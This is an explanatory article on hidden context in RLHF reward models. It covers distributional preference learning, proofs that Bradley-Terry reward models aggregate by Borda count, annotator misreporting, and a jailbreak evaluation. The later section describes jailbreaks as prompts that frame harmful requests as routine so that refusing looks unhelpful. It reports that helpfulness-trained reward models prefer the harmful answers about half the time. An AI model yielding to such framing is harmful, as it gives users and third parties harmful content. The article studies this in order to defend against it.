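# Hidden context in RLHF and distributional preference learning

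## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what hidden context is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly to train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in qualities that nobody can define with an exact rule, such as helpfulness or tact. People compare two answers at a time and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

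A record of one comparison usually contains a prompt, two answers and a choice, but not who made the choice, what that person knew, or what standard they had in mind. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a person's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that standard reward models combine conflicting judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count. They also propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which reward models output a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They posted the paper in December 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.

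### The three steps of RLHF

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this early training, completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and other later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

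The basic procedure has changed little since *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers collected summaries from several sources, including the model in training and the original human-written summary, and asked evaluators to pick the better of two. They fitted a reward model to those choices, then used it to train the summarising model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. The summarising model generated summaries, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers could then repeat the whole process with new summaries.

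Developers usually limit how far the last step can change the model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and a model can find odd text that scores well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A setting, β, controls how strongly training favors higher scores. When β is large, the penalty is weak, and small differences in score can move a lot of probability from one answer to another.

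### From a score gap to a probability

The second step needs a link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which the data record. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes it as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The model assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

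Suppose a scores 2 and b scores 1. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person prefers a. If the gap between the scores is 2, the probability is 0.88, and if it is 0, the probability is 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score leaves every probability the same, and a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

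loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b. Now let 100 people judge this one pair, and let 80 of them choose a. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.8, which takes a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. Stretching the gap to 3 raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.65, because the 20 dissenting choices become expensive. (Had all 100 chosen a, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew and no best score would exist, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores in their analysis.)

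For a single pair, the fitted gap is another way of expressing how the choices split. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, it can also be read as how much better a is than b. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives this assumption from a model of one annotator who has a fixed utility for each response but judges it with random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. The annotator picks the worse response less often when the difference in utility is larger, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often this happens.

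Pooling choices from several annotators makes this inference unreliable. If half the annotators favour a by a gap of 3 and the other half favour b by the same gap, each person chooses their favourite about 95% of the time, but the pooled choices split evenly. A reward model fitted to this pair gives a and b the same score, as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

### Hidden context, formally

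Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z stands for everything else that bears on the judgement. The value of z varies from one comparison to the next according to some distribution. For any given z the choice is simple:

O(a, b, z) = 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), 0 if u(a, z) < u(b, z), and 1/2 if they are equal.

The reward model's training data contain no z. However many comparisons a company collects, all it can learn about the pair is the average of these outcomes:

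p(a, b) = the average of O(a, b, z) over the distribution of z.

Information is lost at two points. Each choice omits the strength of the person's preference, since a mild preference and a very strong one both count as 1. Pooling the choices into a dataset then removes z. The reward model must still produce one number for each response, so training resolves disagreements in the data somehow, even if no engineer decided how.

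*Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a short talk on the work, uses summarisation as its example. The standard method assumes that an annotator's choice between two summaries depends only on their quality, but it may also depend on many things about the annotator. Context is hidden only if it is missing from the reward model's input. If a student's prompt mentions that her parents can't pay for college, her income is no longer hidden in that conversation, and a reward model can in principle learn to score replies to her differently.

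### The Pell Grant example

The paper's example is a company whose AI assistant helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which replies they find more helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers come from high-income families, most of the feedback favours replies that leave the grant out, and RLHF trains the assistant to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some of the minority lose information they needed to work out how to pay for college.

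The paper attaches no utilities to the story, so the following ones are invented. Let leaving the grant out be worth 0 to everyone, and let mentioning it be worth −1 to each high-income user and +10 to each low-income user. The average value of mentioning it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2.

By that measure, the assistant should mention the grant. But four in five users prefer not to see it, so p(mention, omit) is 0.2. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to this pair therefore scores the mention about 1.39 below the omission.

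More data would not help. If the +10 were +2, the average value of mentioning the grant would fall to −0.4, so leaving it out would be better on average. If it were +1,000, leaving it out would be far worse than mentioning it. The recorded choices would be identical in all three cases, because a low-income student can only pick one reply or the other.

Training against the score can make matters worse. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for an idealised run, in which each reply's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × score). If an assistant starts out mentioning the grant half the time, then with β at 1 it ends up mentioning it 20% of the time, which matches the split among users. With β at 5, it mentions the grant in about one reply in a thousand. Real training never reaches this exact optimum, and a real reward model has to spread what it learns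 over many prompts, but the effect is in the same direction, and a four-to-one majority on one question can come close to removing an answer altogether.

The example is hypothetical, and in one respect it is an easy case, since a company could simply ask about income.

### Four sources of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues list four ways in which hidden context arises, and some are much harder to record than income.

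The simplest kind of hidden context is partial observability, where the annotator has information that the model lacks. The paper's example is a preference that depends on the day of the week or the month of the year, in a dataset without dates. A developer who suspects this problem can often fix it by recording more information.

Data may also mix several objectives. The best-known public example is a set of comparisons from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that workers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one in conversations where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model trained on both parts together has no input indicating which question the worker was answering. Even a single worker can mix objectives if the instructions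 ask for one overall verdict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when asked about each separately. Since random choices would produce 50% agreement, mixed objectives seem to explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

Much of the rest may come from differences between people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though they were a screened team of about 40 contractors. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. When z is the annotator's identity, its distribution also depends on who did the labelling, and the labellers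 may not resemble the product's users. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, so their tastes weigh heavily in the average.

The last source of hidden context is irrational or noisy judgement. The paper models it by giving each response a true utility and adding independent, normally distributed random error, as in the classic Thurstone-Mosteller model from psychology. The error is part of z because it affects the choice and no one records it.

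The broad definition of hidden context includes both a lapse of attention and a poor student's need for money, which is a bit odd. It is useful because a theorem about z covers every case at once. But a developer would want to average out the lapse and respond to the need, and neither the definition nor an agreement rate separates the two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) discusses a related ambiguity. People who disagree about a pair of responses may have lasting differences, or they may have seen no real difference between the responses and picked one because they had to.

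### Where learned reward models remain in use

When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was most of what developers did to a language model after its initial training. It is now one stage among several, and in some subjects developers can do without a learned reward. They can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run a program's tests. General conversation has no such check, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still dependent on learned reward models.

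Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 illustrates this split. For mathematics, science and competitive programming, the company trained the model by checking final answers against known ones or running code against test cases. For helpfulness and style, it used a reward model trained only on human preference data, along with AI judges that follow written rubrics. The reward model takes several responses together and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each, rather than using the Bradley-Terry loss. Its input is still only the conversation and the responses, so it has no information about the annotator. Microsoft AI also found that 87.8% of the responses that broke its safety policy received a reward-model score of 3 or more. It therefore used a separate judge for safety, and a response that fails this check gets the minimum reward, however well written it is. This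 approach works when the developer already knows which objectives conflict.

Other 2026 recipes keep this stage but change the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and collected no new human labels, so any hidden context in that model's training data carried over. The developers excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts from this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints.

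Some developers now also train towards written principles. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes later training towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and it still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. A written principle can protect a minority that would be ignored in a head count. In the Pell Grant case, "tell students about aid they may qualify for" would do this. But somebody has to propose that principle and decide what happens when it conflicts with another, such as keeping replies to what the user asked for. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a constitution is itself made by combining people's views, so the disagreement shifts from the answers to the principles.

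## Proofs that a single reward model acts like a Borda vote

With one pair of responses, the gap between the reward model's two scores depends on how people's choices split, so the majority's favourite gets the higher score. Three responses form three pairs, but their scores have only two independent gaps. Ten responses form 45 pairs, with only nine independent gaps. Usually no set of scores fits every pair, so training produces a compromise. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) stress in *Differential Voting* that the loss that recovers the majority view for a single pair acts like a different voting rule across many responses.

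Siththaranjan and colleagues identify that rule as the Borda count, which takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in the eighteenth century. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival below it in the ranking. For reward models, the paper uses an equivalent definition, the response's average win rate:

BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all responses b.

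Here p(a, b) is again the pooled win rate of a against b. The average includes a's comparison with itself, which counts as a tie and contributes 1/2. Theorem 3.1 states that a gets a higher score than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

### Training matches average win rates

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Write σ for the logistic function, so that the Bradley-Terry prediction for a beating b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves it level, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

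average over b of [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)] = 0.

Each term is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Moving p(a, b) to the other side gives

BC(a) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).

So the scores can be wrong about individual pairs, as long as they match each response's average win rate. Let f(t) be the right-hand side with r(a) replaced by a variable t. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because every term in the average does. Since BC(a) = f(r(a)) and BC(b) = f(r(b)), a has a higher Borda count than b exactly when it has a higher score.

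The proof assumes unlimited data, so that every p(a, b) is known exactly. Each response's score can vary independently of the others, and comparisons come from a fixed distribution (Siththaranjan and colleagues choose pairs uniformly at random). The best scores must also be finite, which is why large scores get a small penalty. The proof doesn't assume that any annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model or that annotators agree, so one theorem can cover every kind of hidden context.

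Real training is far from meeting these conditions. A dataset contains a sparse sample of comparisons, and a neural network has to estimate the rest. The theorem is best read as describing the effect of the loss function alone.

### From tournaments to language models

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which every competitor has one true strength. If the competitors also share a common set of opponents, the Borda ranking ranks them by that strength. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues also credit similar work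 by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal from 2014.

The link between Bradley-Terry fitting and Borda was known before 2024. The new work that year was to treat p(a, b) as an average over hidden context, apply the result to RLHF, and compare the resulting ranking with what people would want on average.

Developers can't avoid the Borda vote by dropping the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It implicitly scores each response by how much training raises its probability relative to the starting model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, these scores also rank responses by Borda count. But the scores reflect only the change in probability, so a response with a low Borda count can still be the most likely one after training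 if the starting model strongly favoured it.

### How Borda differs from expected utility

The obvious benchmark is expected utility, the average of a response's utility over all hidden contexts. If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover it. In the Pell Grant example, Borda and expected utility disagree because most users prefer the option that is worse on average. They can also disagree when the majority prefers the option that is better on average.

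Proposition 3.3 shows otherwise, using three responses. The last column below comes from solving the equation above for these figures with a's score set to 0, and is not in the paper.

| Response | Utility | Mean utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 | 0 |
| b | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| c | always 2 | 2 | 0.33 | −1.03 |

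Response a beats each of b and c in 60% of choices, and b beats c in 90%. In each pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility, but b gets the highest score. This happens because a comes last in the 40% of contexts where it is worth nothing, while b's frequent wins over c raise its score. The fitted scores imply that a beats b only 46% of the time. An optimiser that maximised these scores would choose b, which has less than half the mean utility of a.

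Theorem 3.2 shows that Borda and expected utility rank responses in the same order if the deviations of each response's utility from its mean are independent across responses and have the same distribution, plus a mild condition that rules out odd distributions. This is because if a has a higher mean than b and the same spread, a is at least as likely as b to beat any third response. Random slips of judgement plausibly fit these conditions, but differences in taste mostly don't, since an annotator who likes long answers will tend to like all the long ones, and some responses divide people far more than others.

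Theorem 3.4 shows that, in general, no algorithm can recover expected utility from the same data. The proof needs only two responses, a and b. Let a be worth 0 to everyone. In one world, b is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, so its mean is 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its mean is −1. Each response wins half the comparisons in both worlds, so a deterministic algorithm must give the same ranking in both, and that ranking is wrong in at least one. This applies to any method that uses only anonymous choices, whatever its loss function. Halpern and colleagues add that the problem remains when annotators choose with some randomness, unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in utility.

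Proposition 3.5 describes what Borda measures instead:

BC(a) = the average over z of F_z(u(a, z)),

where F_z turns a utility into its percentile among all the responses in context z. Borda replaces each utility with a rank and then averages the ranks. In the table, a's utility of 10 could be 1,000 and its Borda count would still be 0.57, because a response can't do better than first place. When utilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the percentile curve flattens at both ends, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an ordinary average.

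In the Pell Grant case this hurts the low-income students. But the same limit also restrains small groups with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. I don't think mathematics can settle which matters more. Calculating expected utility also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and choosing that scale is both a moral and a technical judgement.

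Borda also favours responses that few people strongly dislike. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, at 4/3 against 1 for medium, but medium summaries win on Borda count by about 0.502 to 0.499. Shirali and colleagues find a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four answers as competing responses and estimated their utilities for each political group. Borda ranked the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. These utilities come from a model of how people choose, so the example shows that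 realistic opinions can produce the effect, but not how often it occurs in RLHF.

### The incentive to misreport

Under Borda, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. Suppose that three annotators rank three responses a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. With two points for first place and one for second, the totals are:

| Reports | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
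| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| The three report a, c, b | 6 | 4 | 5 | a |
| The two then report c, b, a | 6 | 2 | 7 | c |

Response a is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote, but b wins when everyone votes honestly. The three annotators who prefer a can make it win by claiming to prefer c to b. In a comparison dataset, they would choose c whenever the two appeared together. But the other two annotators can retaliate by moving c to the top of their own ranking, since they prefer c to a. Response c then wins, even though all five annotators prefer b to it.

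A voting rule is strategyproof if honesty is always at least as good for a voter as any lie, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this property in methods that keep each annotator's data separate and finds that annotators can still gain by lying. One such method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, is designed to maximize total utility. In the paper's example, response a is worth 1/2 to each of two annotators, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. With honest reports, a wins by 1 to 3/4. If the first annotator answers as though a were worthless, a's total falls to 1/2 and b wins. The paper shows that MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off annotator, has the same weakness. It also constructs a case in which one dishonest annotator drives average utility under Pessimistic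 Social Welfare almost to zero, although a much better response is available.

The paper proves that any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof turns the training problem into an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners must always follow one particular voter. In the worst case, that voter's favourite response is worthless to everyone else, while another response would have suited all of them almost perfectly.

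The proposed remedy only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of a response, then takes the median weight for each feature. An annotator who already wants more of a feature than the median can't move the median by exaggerating. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also assumes the least favourable medians that fit the data. The possible gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

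This requires much more than an ordinary preference dataset provides. The developer must know who made each choice and have enough varied data from every annotator. Utilities must be linear in known features, and the model must be able to adjust each feature independently. One part of the error bound grows with the number of annotators unless each supplies more data. The bound also relies on the median being close to the mean, which is reasonable only when opinion is roughly symmetrical. With the Pell Grant utilities from the previous section, the median stays at −1 however many people take part, while the mean is +1.2.

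None of these papers reports a real case of annotators misreporting to steer a model. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from voting theory and do not test it on people. The main analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues is also theoretical. An and Du (2026) list resistance to strategic annotators as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, but they cite no observed case. To use the tactic, an annotator would need to care about the finished model and have some idea of how others will vote. Paid contractors may have little reason to try it, though an organised group rating a public chatbot's answers might have more.

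### Where the Borda comparison breaks down

A Borda count depends on which responses are in the comparison set. In the example from Proposition 3.3, b leads a only if c makes up more than a quarter of the responses in the comparisons. Adding two paraphrases of b would reduce c's share from a third to a fifth and put a in first place, even if nobody's preferences changed. Shirali and colleagues give an example where raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data doesn't fix this, because the Borda count is an average over the comparison set.

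Language models make the problem worse by producing many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Adding another near-duplicate then barely changes the scores. The weights depend on the similarity measure, which someone still has to choose.

Another problem is the assumption that each response's score can be set independently. Under that assumption, a response that everyone prefers to another always ranks above it. Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters, so a change that improves one prediction can worsen another. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues for reward models that are linear in fixed features. For a broad family of losses, including Bradley-Terry, there are cases in which every annotator prefers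 one response but the fitted model scores the other higher. This can happen when many other comparisons move the shared parameters in the opposite direction. Later work extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in practice.

Developers can also change the voting rule, within limits. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that, among rules that award fixed points for each place in a ranking, only Borda and rescaled versions of it can be calculated from pairwise win rates alone. Plurality voting, for instance, requires the number of people who rank each response first, which can't be calculated from pairwise win rates.

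The Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, can be calculated from pairwise data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already use it in effect, because they collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A 60% win rate then becomes 100%, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the new labels ranks responses by their number of wins. This puts response a first in both the three-response example and the five-annotator example. An and colleagues propose a loss function intended to implement the same rule without first reducing the judgements to the majority's choice. Their consistency theorem covers the order of only one pair at a time, which the ordinary loss also gets right, so it doesn't establish how the new loss ranks three or more responses.

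Copeland also has a drawback, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. In the Pell Grant case, the response that leaves out the grant would still win, and the training labels would no longer show that a fifth of users had wanted to hear about it.

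## Experiments with distributional reward models and jailbreak responses

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, whichever voting rule the developer chooses. A middling score can mean that all the annotators found the response middling, or that half loved it and half hated it. Distributional preference learning (DPL) distinguishes these cases by predicting a distribution of scores for each response, which should match how the response's utility varies with the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose it mainly as a way to detect hidden context, then test whether it can also stop a reward model from favouring harmful answers.

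### Two ways to output a distribution

The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution with those values. When an annotator chooses a over b, the loss is

loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction drops to 64%.

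The categorical version has no bell curve. It places ten score levels evenly between 0 and 1 and outputs a probability for each. Write q(i | a) for the probability that a's score is at level i. The loss is then

loss = −log [sum over all i and j of q(i | a) × q(j | b) × w(i, j)],

where w(i, j) is 1 if level i is higher than level j, 0 if it is lower, and 1/2 if they are the same. This version can describe a response that people either love or hate by putting probability at both ends of the scale. But the loss depends only on which level is higher, so the even spacing is an assumption that the data cannot check.

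Both versions train on the same anonymous choices as a Bradley-Terry model, so they have to infer the spread from results across several responses. In the three-response example from the previous section, a beats b and c 60% of the time each, and b beats c 90% of the time. No set of single scores fits this, because a does equally well against a strong rival and a weak one. A mean-and-variance model can come close with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 50 for a, 0 and 0.5 for b, and −1 and 0.6 for c. It then predicts that a beats b 60% of the time and c 61% of the time, and that b beats c 90% of the time. Response a also has the highest mean, just as it has the highest expected utility. But the fit still gets the distributions wrong, because a's spread is 100 times b's when the true ratio is about eight.

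The spread in DPL comes from disagreement, so it doesn't vanish as data accumulate, unlike the uncertainty many machine-learning methods estimate, which comes from having too little data. If a beats b in 60% of a thousand comparisons and in 60% of a million, the larger dataset only makes the 60% more certain.

To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r squared, or explained variance, from regression:

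r² = variance of μ(a) across responses / (variance of μ(a) across responses + average variance within each response's distribution).

If the responses' mean scores have a variance of 3 and the variance of scores for a single response averages 1, r squared is 0.75, so a quarter of the variation in scores comes from hidden context.

R squared needs careful interpretation because annotators' choices alone don't fully determine the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a constant to all the means in a mean-and-variance model doesn't change any of its predictions, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Neither change affects r squared. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so a model could also raise all its scores for one prompt by the same amount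 without changing any prediction, and that would change r squared. The measure is therefore safest for comparing models with the same design and training procedure.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues add labels for whether each response scores above a low threshold and a high threshold. If 84% of judgements put a response above a threshold at 0 and half put it above a threshold at 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In their experiments, they derived these labels from the scores of other reward models and AI judges. Such labels fix the scale but add no new evidence about how much people disagree.

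### A test with known utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on an artificial problem where they knew every utility. The options are numbers a between 0 and 1, and the hidden context z is a coin flip. If a is below 0.8, its utility is a either way. If a is 0.8 or more, its utility is 2a on heads and 0 on tails. The expected utility of every option is therefore a, so the best option on average is 1.

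The Borda count ranks the options very differently. Calculated from these definitions, it is a + 0.1 below the threshold and a/2 + 0.05 above it, so it drops from almost 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, and an option of 0.79 ranks far above an option of 1. The standard reward model closely followed the Borda count, as Theorem 3.1 predicts, while DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

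The same example shows a weakness in DPL. To predict a choice, DPL draws a score for each response independently, but one annotator judges both responses in the same context. For example, the options 0.85 and 0.95 are worth 1.7 and 1.9 on heads, so the larger one wins. On tails both are worth nothing, and the tie counts as half a win. The larger option therefore wins 75% of the time in the data.

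If the two scores are drawn independently from their true distributions, there are four equally likely outcomes. The larger option wins in two of them (1.9 against 1.7, and 1.9 against 0), loses in one (0 against 1.7) and ties in one, for a win rate of 62.5%. Both percentages are calculated from the definitions and do not appear in the paper. A DPL model with exactly the right distributions would therefore make the wrong prediction, and training would push it away from those distributions. The problem arises only when the same context affects both options. For 0.85 against 0.5, both calculations give 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when DPL estimates the distributions accurately.

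More pairwise comparisons would not solve this. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study normally distributed utilities that can be correlated. They prove that, with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, and every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations.

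Asking people to pick the best of three options reveals how the options' utilities are correlated. Suppose that two of the options are near copies, which each person values almost equally, and the third is unrelated but has the same mean and spread. The third wins about half of the three-way choices, and each copy wins about a quarter. If all three were unrelated, each would win a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices determine both the means and the correlations, apart from the overall level and scale of the utilities. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps pairwise data but adds a correlation term to the loss, estimated from how many annotators call a pair a tie.

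Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make the related objection that DPL doesn't record which views belong to the same person. Suppose steps A and B of a task each benefit only the first of two equal groups, and step C benefits only the second. Each step has the same distribution of utilities, so DPL can't distinguish doing A and B, which is unfair, from doing B and C, which is fair. They propose instead learning a set of complete reward functions, ideally including one for each group. They consider the problem harmless when a language model gives a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own distribution. This is true once the distribution is known, but as the 75% example shows, the independence assumption can distort the distribution during training.

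### The jailbreak test

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give a harmful answer it would normally withhold. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a routine task so that refusing looks unhelpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons, which mix the two standards, to test whether the mixture makes a reward model favour jailbroken answers.

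The two parts of the original data contain such different prompts that reward models could infer the objective from the prompt, so it was not well hidden. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When it labeled by the original objective, its labels matched the human ones 63% of the time. The relabeling made the experiment cleaner, but it also made the hidden context much stronger than in the data Anthropic released, so the results don't show how much hidden context contributes to jailbreaks in deployed chatbots.

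The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, after replacing its word-predicting layer with a layer that had one output for standard preference learning, two for mean-and-variance DPL or ten for categorical DPL. The test responses came from Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt's collection of ChatGPT and Claude answers to jailbreak prompts. The researchers kept the 187 pairs in which one chatbot had answered safely and the other harmfully. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model's scores match human choices on Anthropic's helpfulness test set.

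| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy | r squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | – |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | – |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% | – |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% | 0.53 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% | 0.53 |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% | 0.41 |
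| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% | 0.41 |

The model trained only on harmlessness data rarely scored the harmful response higher, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher about half the time, probably because complying looks more helpful than refusing. Training on both kinds of data gave a result in between.

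DPL detected the mixture, since r squared was lower on the combined data than on either dataset alone. For the mean-and-variance version, r squared was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. But a developer can't tell from a single value whether a dataset mixes objectives, because 0.53 is the result for combined data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other. The categorical values may be low because the researchers added a small bonus for spread-out distributions to keep training stable.

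Ranked by their means, both DPL models did worse than the standard model on jailbreaks. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which ranks each response by its 0.01 quantile, the value that its score falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution this is about μ − 2.33σ. With invented numbers, the reversal looks like this:

| Response | Mean | Variance | 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
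| Safe | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Harmful | 1.5 | 2.25 | −1.99 |

In this example, the model predicts that annotators would choose the harmful response over the safe one 62% of the time, and it gives the harmful response a higher mean score. But annotators who judge by harmlessness rate that response very low, which widens its score distribution and pulls its lower quantile well below that of the safe response.

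The test set has only 187 pairs, so rates of 25.1%, 20.3% and 13.4% correspond to 47, 38 and 25 pairs. The nine-pair improvement from mean-and-variance DPL could easily be chance, but the 22-pair improvement from categorical DPL is harder to dismiss. The safe and harmful answers in each pair also came from different chatbots, so differences in style may have affected some of the scores.

Risk-averse scoring also penalises any response that some people dislike, even if others badly need it, a drawback that this test doesn't measure. In the Pell Grant example, with the utilities invented earlier, mentioning the grant has a 0.01 quantile of −1, compared with 0 for leaving it out. A risk-averse assistant would therefore leave the grant out even if DPL had learned everyone's utilities perfectly.

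The researchers scored existing responses but did not train a chatbot against the new scores. Training one would be a harder test, because reinforcement learning might find harmful responses for which the reward model underestimates the spread of scores. The experiment dealt with competing objectives, so it does not show whether DPL would resist annotators who misreport their preferences.

A developer who knows which objective each label reflects can instead train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine their scores explicitly. The harmlessness model's 3.7% jailbreak rate suggests that this could work better than DPL. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend DPL for cases where nobody recorded the objective or where annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

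### Recovering separate groups of users

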